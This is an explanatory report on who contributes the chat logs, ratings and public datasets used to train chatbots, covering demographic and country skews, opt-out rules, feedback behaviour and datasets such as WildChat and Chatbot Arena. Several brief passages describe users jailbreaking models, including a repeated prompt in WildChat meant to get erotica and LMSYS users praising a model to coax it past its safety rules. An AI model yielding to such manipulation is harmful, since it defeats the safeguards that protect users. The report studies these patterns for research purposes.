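Usage is balanced between men and women worldwide, but the split varies widely by country. In Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, people with feminine names send clearly more messages than people with masculine ones. The reverse is true in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, Mali and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Someone who looked only at the global average could miss that the Urdu or Bengali part of the data came mostly from men.

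It's less clear whether poorer countries are catching up. OpenAI says the adoption gap is closing, and by May 2025 it reported use growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But Daepp and Slaughter describe the gap as widening, citing Microsoft research in which AI adoption grew twice as fast in the Global North as in the Global South by the second half of 2025.

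Part of the disagreement may come from how each company measures growth. Suppose use rises from 2% to 6% of adults in a poor country and from 20% to 28% in a rich one. Use has tripled in the poor country and grown by 40% in the rich one, but the gap between them has widened from 18 percentage points to 22. OpenAI's August release also compares countries by their rank in messages per person, and a country can climb several places while remaining far behind the leaders. The two companies' figures also cover different products and periods, so they don't settle the question.

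The most recent release, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), came out in October and covers messages up to September 2026. It still leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI says it probably under-represents business and technical use. Signals therefore describes only some of the people whose data was used to train GPT-6 Astra, because the training data also came from Codex users.

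### What the broad categories hide

OpenAI publishes totals and keeps the conversations private, so outsiders can't see what "practical guidance" means in a particular country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which has the same main title as OpenAI's study, instead uses copies of chat histories that the researchers paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share. They recruited the users through Clickworker, a website for small paid online tasks. The participants shared 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026 and reported their age and gender.

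The researchers first sorted the conversations by the companies' own categories, including a division into work, coursework and personal use that Anthropic developed for its Claude chatbot. They then used software to group conversations with similar meanings, without a preset list of topics. The software formed 500 small groups per country and merged them into 36 to 53 topics. Language models drafted a name for each topic, and the researchers reviewed the names.

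| Country | Users | Men | Median age | Personal use | Prominent topics (share of conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 557 | 77% | 25 | 61.5% | Health and wellness (8.0%), earning money online (5.7%) |
| Nigeria | 243 | 53% | 30 | 55.0% | Current affairs (7.0%) |
| Brazil | 246 | 45% | 32 | 63.7% | Health and wellness (9.2%), self-reflection (5.5%) |
| Pakistan | 206 | 76% | 24 | 55.4% | Urdu–English translation (7.2%), earning money online (5.9%) |

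OpenAI's broad categories can count questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice as practical guidance. Its finer list of 24 topics includes health and translation but has no separate topic for religion or earning money online. Religious questions formed their own topic in Nigeria and Pakistan, but not in the other two countries. A company that balances its training data by broad topic could lose most of these questions without noticing, because the total for practical guidance would stay the same.

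Filtering chats by language could also remove more of one kind than another. In India, keeping only English chats would remove about 11% of conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to carry out a task, but about 31% of those in which they shared feelings or reflections. These figures are approximate because the language detector often misreads Hindi typed in Roman letters, but the same pattern appeared in Nigeria and Pakistan. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella traced most of the difference to subject matter, since people tend to discuss personal subjects in their own language whether or not they are sharing feelings.

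They also report that expressive conversations grew from a few percent to about a fifth of the total. That level is almost certainly too high. When one of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, only 35% of those the classifier had marked as expressive really were, and the classifier had caught 78% of the real ones. If those rates hold generally, a measured share of 20% means a true share of about 9%. The increase itself is more believable, because the measured share also rose for 81% of individual users between their first and last three active months. But ChatGPT also became more conversational in these years, so users may have been responding to that change.

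Clickworker's members are not typical of their countries. They do paid tasks online, which probably explains some of the interest in earning money online, and many are students. The sample is also too small to show much about differences between men and women or between age groups. Of 21 such differences that looked real at first, only four remained after a correction for the number of comparisons. One was that women in India used ChatGPT for coursework more than men did (26% of conversations against 18%).

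People who donate their chat histories also vary a lot in how much they use the product. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam and colleagues, 2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people on Prolific, a similar recruitment site. The participants averaged about 460 conversations each, nearly three times the average of 162 in the four-country study, but half of them had 60 or fewer.

### Different products attract different uses

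ChatGPT's users are a poor guide to the users of other chatbots. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, a much smaller share than earlier studies had found for other chatbots, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth*. Some of the difference comes from programmers working outside ChatGPT. Orland suggests that many use OpenAI's models through the API, which the study didn't cover, and OpenAI says that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. Technical help fell from 18% to just over 10% of work-related ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025.

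Anthropic publishes statistics on how people use Claude in the Anthropic Economic Index. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that the Index shows Claude use heavily concentrated in high-income countries. They applied its method of sorting chats by purpose to their own data and found that work and coursework each made up about a fifth of ChatGPT conversations in the four countries. Usage is harder to compare directly between the companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI each choose which products and accounts to include, and because a coding session with hundreds of steps is hard to weigh against a single question.

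The amount of role-play can vary widely between products. Games and role-play made up 0.4% of the conversations in OpenAI's study, while Meta built its AI characters largely for this kind of chat. If both companies trained on a random sample of their logs, Meta's training data would contain many examples of a chatbot staying in character, and OpenAI's would contain almost none. Neither sample would show what the public as a whole wants from a chatbot, because people choose a product partly for what it already does well.

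A company with several products also has to decide how much weight to give data from each one in training. Programmers using Codex and teenagers asking ChatGPT for advice may prefer very different answers to the same question, and the balance between them depends on how OpenAI samples their data as well as on how many people use each product.

### Who is still missing

Most of the world's adults still don't use ChatGPT, which OpenAI said in August 2026 had more than 1 billion users. Some of them use a different chatbot or encounter AI only inside a search engine or WhatsApp, and some don't use AI at all. The German data suggests that non-users in 2023 were older and had less schooling, but people who avoid chatbots today may have other reasons, such as distrust, that usage statistics can't measure.

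Language keeps some people from using chatbots. Daepp and Slaughter cite a finding that adoption is 20% lower than expected in countries where most people speak languages with little text online, after accounting for demographics, economic advantage and internet access. Many chatbot users there switch to English, so their own languages make up an even smaller share of the logs than their speakers do of the users.

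OpenAI's statistics exclude users who declare an age under 18, but not children who give a false age. Children's chats may still be in the training data. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reveals How (and Which) People Are Using ChatGPT* mentions a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which about one in three teenagers used chatbots for social interaction and relationships.

Companies differ in how they handle children's chats. According to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot*, most developers take no steps to remove children's input from training. Google has said it will train on teenagers' data if they opt in. Microsoft says it collects data from under-18s but does not use it to build language models. Anthropic bars under-18s from having accounts but does not require proof of age.

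OpenAI's country figures also leave out people in countries where it offers no service. Some of them probably use ChatGPT anyway through a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. Their chats would then be counted under that country, because OpenAI estimates location from the internet address. OpenAI warns that VPNs can make these estimates wrong.

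## Whose chats and ratings reach the training set?

ChatGPT's feedback comes from only some of its users. By default, OpenAI can train on the chats of a student with a free account but not on those of an engineer whose employer pays for a business account, even if the engineer uses ChatGPT far more. The student can opt out of training or exclude a particular chat, and the engineer can sometimes make a chat available for training by rating it.

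### Personal and work accounts

Chatbot companies generally train on chats from personal accounts unless the user objects, and leave out chats from organisations unless the customer agrees. The table gives the rules for five chatbots, based on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and help pages from Microsoft and xAI (2025), which developed Grok.

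| Chatbot | Does the company train on personal accounts? | Accounts it leaves out by default | What a rating can share after the user opts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on Free, Plus and Pro, unless the user turns it off | Business, Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare, API | The whole conversation |
| Claude | Yes, on Free, Pro and Max, if the user allows it | Claude for Work, Government and Education, API | The whole conversation |
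| Gemini | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | Different terms may apply to work and school accounts | The feedback and up to 24 hours of chats |
| Copilot | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Work and school accounts, Microsoft 365 apps | Microsoft mentions no such exception |
| Grok | Yes, unless the user turns it off | Business customers, API | The feedback |

In March 2025, Google had its Keep Activity setting, then called Gemini Apps Activity, on by default for adults. Grok has changed owners since then, and according to SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs*, the SpaceX company that now offers it to businesses doesn't train on their prompts or the answers they get.

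*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 policies and help pages from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. They could study only what the companies say they may do, and a company may train on a small fraction of the chats it has permission to use.

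Meta AI is missing from the table because the information about it is older. King and colleagues found that Meta trained on chats with it by default and offered no clear way to refuse. Meta also used posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not private messages. Axios' *What AI knows about you* (2024) reported that people on Facebook and Instagram could opt out only if they lived in Europe or Brazil. The lack of an opt-out elsewhere is bad for privacy, but it removes one selection effect, because people who would have refused stay in the data.

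Leaving out organisations removes a lot of professional use. Chats from a doctor on ChatGPT for Healthcare, a lawyer on her firm's Enterprise plan or a start-up using the API are excluded unless the organisation opts in, while those from a freelance translator with a Plus account are included. The feedback therefore probably comes disproportionately from personal questions and from people who work for themselves or use their own account at work. Coding is a partial exception, because Anthropic's rules for personal plans also cover its coding tool, Claude Code.

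The situation was nearly the reverse in 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT on prompts from API customers and the general public had no part in it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company now leaves API data out by default, but customers can opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, OpenAI's test page for the API. Companies can also pay professionals to write examples, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. But a lawyer paid to write an example has no client waiting, so she may not notice the faults that would annoy her at work.

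Some chats can enter training even if the user has opted out. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, its programme for sensitive security work, whatever the user's setting, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic may use conversations it has flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team. These exceptions probably affect how models handle dangerous requests more than how they do everyday tasks such as writing an email.

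### Anthropic's change of terms in 2025

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic trained on few consumer chats. Under its old rule, set out in *I would like to input sensitive data into free Claude.ai*, the company used a conversation only if the user had rated it or otherwise given permission, or if the company had flagged it for safety review. The ordinary users who could influence Claude through their chats were therefore mainly those who had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

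In August 2025, Anthropic began asking everyone on the Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their new and resumed chats and coding sessions (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). It first gave existing users until 28 September to decide, then extended the deadline to 8 October. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days if the user refuses.

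King and colleagues count the new rule as training by default, while Anthropic describes it as a choice. Users probably refuse more often when they all have to answer a question than when they have to find a switch in a settings menu, though many accept whatever a pop-up suggests. The rule gave Anthropic access to a much larger group of users, and probably a less unusual one, because it no longer consists mainly of people who like to rate answers.

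### Who opts out

The companies do not state on their privacy pages how many people opt out or who they are, and King and colleagues offer no estimate. They expect most users to leave the setting alone, as people usually do with defaults, especially when they cannot see the effect. They also criticise the label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think is meant to make people feel guilty about turning it off.

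If few people opt out, the overall effect is small. If 5% of users opt out, for example, excluding them can change the share of users who prefer one kind of answer by at most five percentage points, even if they all want the opposite of everyone else. The effect on a single topic can be much larger. If half of the people who ask about their medical records have opted out, the remaining chats on that topic come from the half who worry less about privacy, and they may also be happier for a chatbot to ask personal questions.

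People can also withhold a single conversation without changing any setting. OpenAI and Google don't train on temporary chats, Anthropic doesn't train on incognito chats, and xAI doesn't train on private ones. People probably choose these modes for subjects that embarrass or worry them, so those subjects are likely rarer in the training data than in actual use.

Users lose more features by opting out of training with some products than with others. ChatGPT users who turn off training keep their chat history, but Gemini users who turn off Keep Activity get no history of future chats and can no longer connect Gemini to Google Workspace apps such as Gmail and Google Docs. People who rely on Gemini to search their email therefore have a strong reason to leave the setting on, and they are probably over-represented in the chats Google can use. Even with the setting off, Google may turn chats into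 anonymised data to improve its services.

Opting out also covers only future conversations. OpenAI promises to leave new ones out of training, and Microsoft's opt-out has the same limit. Someone who used ChatGPT heavily in 2023 and opted out in 2026 may still have influenced several models.

Microsoft's rules vary the most by country. It does not train on Copilot chats from Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures, but these exclusions probably remove most Copilot users who write in Hebrew, Korean or Vietnamese. Portuguese chats can still come from Portugal, but most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil. Microsoft says it may gradually extend training to some of the countries it now excludes.

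The companies also differ in how they treat people without an account. Microsoft never trains on their chats. OpenAI lets them turn training off in their browser. In its 2025 FAQ, xAI said that signed-out users in some regions outside the EU and UK could not opt out. Many of these people are probably casual users or newcomers, so logs that leave out their chats would under-represent those groups.

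Whether a chat is used for training can also depend on the user's age. King and colleagues think Meta and OpenAI probably train on teenagers' chats by default, since both accept users from age 13 and neither explains how it treats teenagers' data. A 16-year-old who asks ChatGPT for help with homework may therefore help to train the next model, but the same question typed into Copilot won't be used for training if the teenager is signed in with the correct age.

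Grok is unusual because many people use it inside the social network X. X may share Grok chats with xAI, Grok's developer, for training, along with public posts and data on how people engage with them. Users can turn this off. Outsiders don't know how much of the training data comes from each source, and Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI a zero for disclosing which of its products supply the usage data in its models.

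### Who presses the rating buttons

As the table shows, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can bring a chat into training even after the user has opted out. A separate version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* covers commercial customers, whose chats Anthropic leaves out by default but may also use if they send feedback. A rating lets OpenAI or Anthropic use the whole conversation, so a thumbs-down on the last of forty answers gives them the other thirty-nine as well.

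The best available evidence on who gives ratings is still Cooper and Zafiroglu's May 2023 survey of ChatGPT users. They recruited participants through their own social media accounts, forums for programmers and AI enthusiasts, a ChatGPT Discord group, and the recruitment site Prolific. Of the 526 respondents, 63% were men, and more than three-quarters were under 35. Over half lived in continental Europe, and 21% worked or had worked in AI or data science.

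Of these respondents, 76% had clicked thumbs up or down, 63% had compared a second attempt with the first, and 29% had written a comment. These figures are far too high to represent ordinary users, because the researchers used a screening question to find Prolific volunteers who had given feedback. Respondents also answered from memory. Among those who had used the thumbs, 53% believed they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT.

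Comparisons within the sample are more useful, although they show only small differences. Cramér's V measures how strongly two characteristics are linked, from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). It was 0.17 between how often people used ChatGPT and whether they clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with daily users more likely to click. Writing comments was linked to earlier experience with AI tools (0.15) and to region (0.19). All three links remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but knowing how often someone used ChatGPT would barely help predict whether they rated it.

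Otherwise, Cooper and Zafiroglu found that demographic groups gave each type of feedback in roughly equal proportions. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample had so many young men and AI enthusiasts that it can't show much about retired people or complete beginners. It also included few infrequent users, and people who had given up on ChatGPT had little reason to answer.

The 152 people who had written comments most often gave contributing to AI development as their main motive, followed by commenting on a particular use, reporting bugs and suggesting new features. Concern about the social or ethical side of an answer was the least common of the listed motives, even though OpenAI had asked the public to report harms when it launched ChatGPT.

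Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the interface, which they think leads people to see their role as improving the product's performance. The mix of respondents may be as important a cause, since people from programming forums are used to filing bug reports. Either way, a company that relied on such comments would learn a lot about errors but little about whether the model should have given a certain kind of advice at all. A thumbs-down without a comment could come from a moral objection, but the company would have to guess the reason.

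The rating system also limited the feedback. Users could not change a rating later, so a thumbs-up for advice they liked remained even if they found out a week later that the advice was wrong. The interface also gave them no way to discuss an answer with one another before rating it.

It is unclear how many answers get a rating. Cooper and Zafiroglu had no access to the ratings and noted that neither the number nor the characteristics of the people who rate ChatGPT were freely available. The companies' current privacy pages explain what may happen to a rated chat but give no figure for how often users rate answers. An outsider therefore can't tell whether one user in five rates answers or one in five hundred, and that share greatly affects how unusual the raters might be.

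### Who reacts inside the chat

Implicit feedback doesn't require clicking a rating button, but it comes only from people who continue the conversation. Liu and colleagues studied implicit feedback in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, while many LMSYS users came to test and compare models.

In the conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, feedback became more common as a chat went on. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, and so did 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. Most of the feedback was negative.

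These rates overstate how common feedback is. The LMSYS conversations came from a set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The 34 WildChat conversations were chosen at random, but all had at least two user messages. If someone asks one question, gets a poor answer and closes the window, the log contains no complaint and looks the same as if the answer had been perfect.

Persistence also affects how much feedback each person gives. More than half of the feedback messages in the WildChat sample (85 of 165) were the user's fifth message or later. People who give feedback this late think the model can still get it right, or have no better option. They may be more patient than most users, or more experienced at getting a chatbot to do what they want.

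A company also has to recognise the feedback. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini examples and asked it to find feedback in full conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback the researchers had labelled, and 61% of what it marked was feedback. If such a classifier recognises "that's wrong" more easily than a polite hint, users who complain bluntly will have more influence than those who don't. The researchers did not test this, but a company should, because politeness varies between languages and cultures.

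Liu and colleagues used the same automatic method on thousands of messages to see which requests lead to feedback, so the method's errors affect these results too. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Some people in LMSYS praised a model to encourage it to break its safety rules. The requests that drew praise were also the least clear and detailed on average in LMSYS, but the most clear and detailed in WildChat. Praise can therefore indicate nearly opposite things about requests in two products, depending on why people use them.

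Refusals explained little of the criticism. Fewer than 3% of answers were refusals, and the share was about the same whether users had praised the answer, criticised it or said nothing about it.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether this feedback was useful for training. They trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, using four methods. One encouraged answers that users had praised and discouraged those they had criticised. In the other three, GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote new answers for the small models to imitate. It answered random requests in one, requests that had drawn a complaint in another, and those same requests with the complaint in view in the third. The table shows the results with WildChat data on two tests, both judged by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users.

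| Training method | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
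| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions but substantially lowered them on the hard ones. Mistral scored 31.8 on WildBench after training on answers that took complaints into account, compared with 56.2 after training on answers to random requests. Vicuna did worse than it had before any further training. With LMSYS data, Vicuna's drop on the hard questions was about as large, but Mistral's was much smaller (from 49.0 to 41.5), and Mistral gained nothing on the short ones.

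Liu and colleagues suggest that the requests in WildBench are mostly clear and complete. A complaint often adds something the user left out the first time, so a model trained on complaints learns to guess at unstated wishes. These guesses are unhelpful when a user has already stated everything, and they reflect what the people who complained wanted. If most complaints about length come from users who want more detail, for example, the model will learn to add detail for everyone.

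This supports learning from users' replies less strongly than the self-distillation experiments did. Those experiments adjusted single words in the old answer, while Liu and colleagues had the model imitate whole new answers. The models also differed, so it isn't certain which method is better. But a company can't assume that more feedback from users will improve its model for its other users.

### How heavy users count many times over

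Companies collect conversations and clicks, so people who use a chatbot more have more influence on its training. Karnam and colleagues collected 138,000 ChatGPT conversations from 300 volunteers. Half of the volunteers had 60 or fewer conversations each, so together that half supplied at most 9,000, or 6.5% of the total. Study volunteers may not be typical, but if a company trained on every conversation from such a group, almost all of its data would come from the more active half.

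If the company took no more than 60 conversations from each person, the more active half would supply 9,000 conversations instead of at least 129,000, but the company would discard at least 87% of the data. Companies that already have far more chats than they can use, as Meta does with its AI characters, could probably discard that much. OpenAI capped prompts at 200 per customer for InstructGPT, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions a limit per person on its current privacy pages.

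Ratings can be more uneven than chats if heavy users rate a larger share of the answers they get. Suppose a daily user gets 600 answers a month and rates one in 20, while an occasional user gets 20 and rates one in 50. The daily user gets 30 times as many answers but gives 75 times as many ratings (30 a month against 0.4). The real gap may be smaller, because Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey found only a weak link between frequent use and rating.

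One reasonable argument against capping each user's contribution is that heavy users should count for more if the aim is to improve the average answer rather than to please the average person. Someone who asks thirty times as many questions will get thirty times as many of the model's answers. The argument is strongest for skills such as fixing code. It is weaker for tone or for how readily the model agrees with people, because a default that suits the heaviest users may be why others use the product less.

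Privacy protections can make a per-person cap harder to apply. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company automatically separates chats and ratings from the user's ID before it uses them, and it doesn't combine ratings with the person's other conversations. Without the ID, a company can't distinguish 500 chats by one person from one chat each by 500 people, so it would have to apply the cap before removing the ID or replace the ID with a random code. Anthropic doesn't say whether it does either. Signed-out users and people with several accounts are even harder to count, because the company may never have known that their chats came from the same person.

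## Who contributed to the public chat and preference datasets?

Companies keep most of their chat logs private, so outsiders study self-selected feedback using a few public datasets. Contributors to these datasets also chose to take part, many of them to use a chatbot for free. The table compares five of the datasets. Most of the figures come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced two of them. The unsafe share is the percentage of users' messages that OpenAI's moderation software flagged, for example as sexual, violent or hateful.

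| Dataset | Contents | Contributors | English | Unsafe | Records age and gender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Chats that volunteers wrote and ranked | Over 13,500 volunteers | 56% | 0.5% | Only in a separate survey |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share | Unknown | 92% | 0.2% | No |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Chats with 25 models | 210,479 IP addresses | 78% | 3.1% | No |
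| WildChat | Chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 204,736 IP addresses | 53% | 6.1% | No |
| Chatbot Arena (to January 2024) | Votes between two answers | About 90,000 users | 77% | 3% | No |

An IP address identifies an internet connection, so one person can appear under several addresses and a whole office under one.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to create free training data for chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that the volunteers wrote both sides of each conversation. One person typed a request, another answered as the chatbot, and others rated and ranked the answers. They produced about 153,000 messages and 461,000 quality ratings.

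Volunteers earned points, which moved them up daily, weekly and all-time leaderboards. An answer earned more points if other volunteers ranked it highly, so people had a reason to write what the others liked. A small number of very active volunteers supplied a large part of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues think the data probably over-represents those volunteers' values and interests.

The project surveyed its volunteers through an announcement on its channel on the chat platform Discord. Of the 270 people who answered, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. These are the best figures available for any of the five datasets, but they cover only about 2% of the contributors. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the survey favoured people who used Discord and were active at the time. More than 95% of respondents were glad they had contributed, but people who had lost interest after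 a few tasks probably never saw the announcement.

The survey may still be a better guide to who wrote the data than to who volunteered. If the most active volunteers were more likely to answer it and also wrote more of the messages, then young men wrote much of the dataset, even if many women and older people contributed one or two messages.

Publicity also influenced who joined. Spanish was the second most common language, with about 18% of messages, because well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community had promoted the project. Chinese made up only 4%.

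The project then used Tideman's method to combine the volunteers' rankings of each set of answers into one consensus order. This voting rule compares the answers in pairs and gives priority to the largest majorities. If two volunteers prefer answer A to answer B and a third prefers B, the consensus ranks A above B. The consensus doesn't record the third volunteer's preference, so a reward model trained on it gets the same signal from this split vote as from a unanimous one.

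In the project's guidelines, the organisers told volunteers not to rank answers by length or personal belief, and to give at least two common viewpoints when a user asked the assistant for an opinion. The rankings therefore reflect the organisers' rules as well as the volunteers' preferences.

### Free chatbots in return for the logs

Between April 2023 and May 2024, Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by offering free chatbots that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the time, ChatGPT users had to pay for GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to let the researchers collect and publish their conversations.

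About 22% of the WildChat data came from the United States, 16% from Russia, 10% from China and 5% from Hong Kong. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Hong Kong, so many users there probably came to WildChat's chatbot because they couldn't easily use ChatGPT itself. WildChat therefore includes many people who would be mostly absent from a company's own logs.

The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and people posted links to them on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues therefore suspect most visitors worked in IT or had some connection to it. They also think anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that required registration.

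The share of toxic messages supports the point about anonymity. OpenAI's software flagged 6.1% of users' messages and a second tool, Detoxify, flagged 8.1%. They often flagged different messages, and at least one tool flagged 10.5%. The researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the combined figure is probably more accurate. Of the messages that OpenAI's software flagged, 88.5% were sexual.

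Some of this came from a few persistent users. One jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model break its safety rules and write erotica, appeared 3,903 times in WildChat, but only 211 users sent it, an average of 18 times each.

WildChat has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic towards the end of the dataset, much of which was not real conversation, and therefore uses only data from before September 2024. Without such a check, a company that trained a model on an open site's logs could end up with one that had learned from automated scripts.

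LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a website where LMSYS, a research group, offered free access to 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors could chat with one model or compare two, and the group published model rankings to keep them interested. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, say that most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. They offer no survey to support this, but it fits the finding in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) that users tended to send adversarial and explicit prompts early on, as people testing a model might.

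The kind of chat also depended heavily on the model. Of 31,111 conversations with Vicuna-33B, an open model with few safeguards, 7,083 (23%) contained a request that the moderation software flagged, and 6,721 contained a flagged answer. Llama-2-13B-chat, which usually refused, had 831 flagged requests in 29,971 conversations (3%) and only 53 flagged answers. People who wanted such content probably chose the model that provided it, or stayed longer once they found it. A developer who trained on one model's logs instead of the other's would therefore get a different set of users, even though both models were on the same website.

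### How their questions compare with ordinary ChatGPT use

Programming made up only 4.2% of messages in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, but it was the main subject in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues used software to sort 100,000 of its English conversations into 20 groups by meaning. Five groups were about code and software, and these held most of the questions. Three others were about unsafe topics. Two groups contained many near-identical prompts, which scripts may have submitted.

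WildChat also has a larger share of writing requests than ordinary use. In a sample of its English conversations, 62% of opening requests were for creative writing or help with writing, and only 7% were for coding. In OpenAI's study, writing made up about 28% of conversations, though the two studies define writing differently, so the gap is approximate. *WildVis* (2024), which introduced a tool for exploring these datasets, also found more creative writing in WildChat than in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat contained a cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

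Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat both lean towards technical users, because people had to seek out an unusual website. The topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M support this, but WildChat's don't, because its share of coding was only slightly higher than ChatGPT's. If most of WildChat's visitors did work in IT, they came mainly for help with other things, and a developer who knew only where they had come from would have guessed their questions wrongly.

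WildChat's prompts cover a wide range. Zhao and colleagues trained a copy of the same small model on each of several datasets, then measured how well it predicted the users' opening prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted OpenAssistant's and ShareGPT's prompts better than any other copy except the ones trained on those datasets. This range is useful for a developer who wants varied requests, but it doesn't mean that the users were varied, since a small group with many interests could produce such prompts.

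Missing records make it hard to check who contributed. WildChat includes each user's country and state, browser details and a scrambled version of the IP address, which lets researchers link some conversations by the same person. LMSYS-Chat-1M has far less of this information, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) points out. Neither dataset records age, gender, education or occupation, so researchers can't compare what men and women asked for, or give more weight to groups that rarely took part.

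*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes one attempt to fill the gap, a browser extension that lets people donate and rate their chats and optionally give their age, country and gender. Asking people is better than guessing from names, but it adds another selection effect, because age and gender are recorded only for those willing to fill in the form. PRISM, a dataset built by recruiting people born in 75 countries, depends less on who happens to volunteer.

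### Who votes in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began as part of the same LMSYS website. A visitor types any request and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one of them, calls it a tie or says both are bad, and only then learns which models they were. The site uses the votes to rank the models with the Bradley-Terry model, which Meta also uses to train its reward model.

By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. Chiang and colleagues say that free access to more than 50 models encouraged people to take part. Votes jumped whenever the site added new models or updated its ranking, which suggests that many voters followed AI news closely. Chiang and colleagues found that the votes agreed well with experts' judgements. This is evidence that voters could recognise a good answer, but the experts may have shared some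 of the voters' tastes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) says that Arena's users are disproportionately developers, and that this may explain why so many prompts are puzzles and mathematics problems. It cites an analysis of a public sample of 33,000 conversations, which found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so users could not submit a long report for comment.

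The voters have changed over time. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Russian went from 1% to nearly 16% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16% in March 2024, when the site introduced a separate ranking for Chinese, but fell back to 6% by January 2025. The people who run such a site can therefore change who takes part by adding a feature.

The site is now called Arena and still offers free access to leading models in return for comparisons. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues wrote that they suggested no prompts because they wanted visitors to ask about whatever they liked. By November 2026, Arena's home page listed suggestions such as making a game, building a dashboard or launching an online shop. Nearly all involve creating software, which probably adds to the share of technical requests.

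In the mid-November 2026 ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on AI rankings. On the usual scale for such scores, a 24-point gap means voters would prefer Gemini to Claude about 53% of the time, so voters with slightly different tastes could put these models in another order.

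### Length, style and rising standards

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. A researcher can estimate how much this matters by adding a term for length to the formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + b·ℓ)))

Here d is the difference in quality between the two models, ℓ is how much longer answer A is, and b is how strongly voters favour length. If the models are equally good (d = 0) and the extra length adds 0.3 points (an invented number), the longer answer wins 57% of the time.

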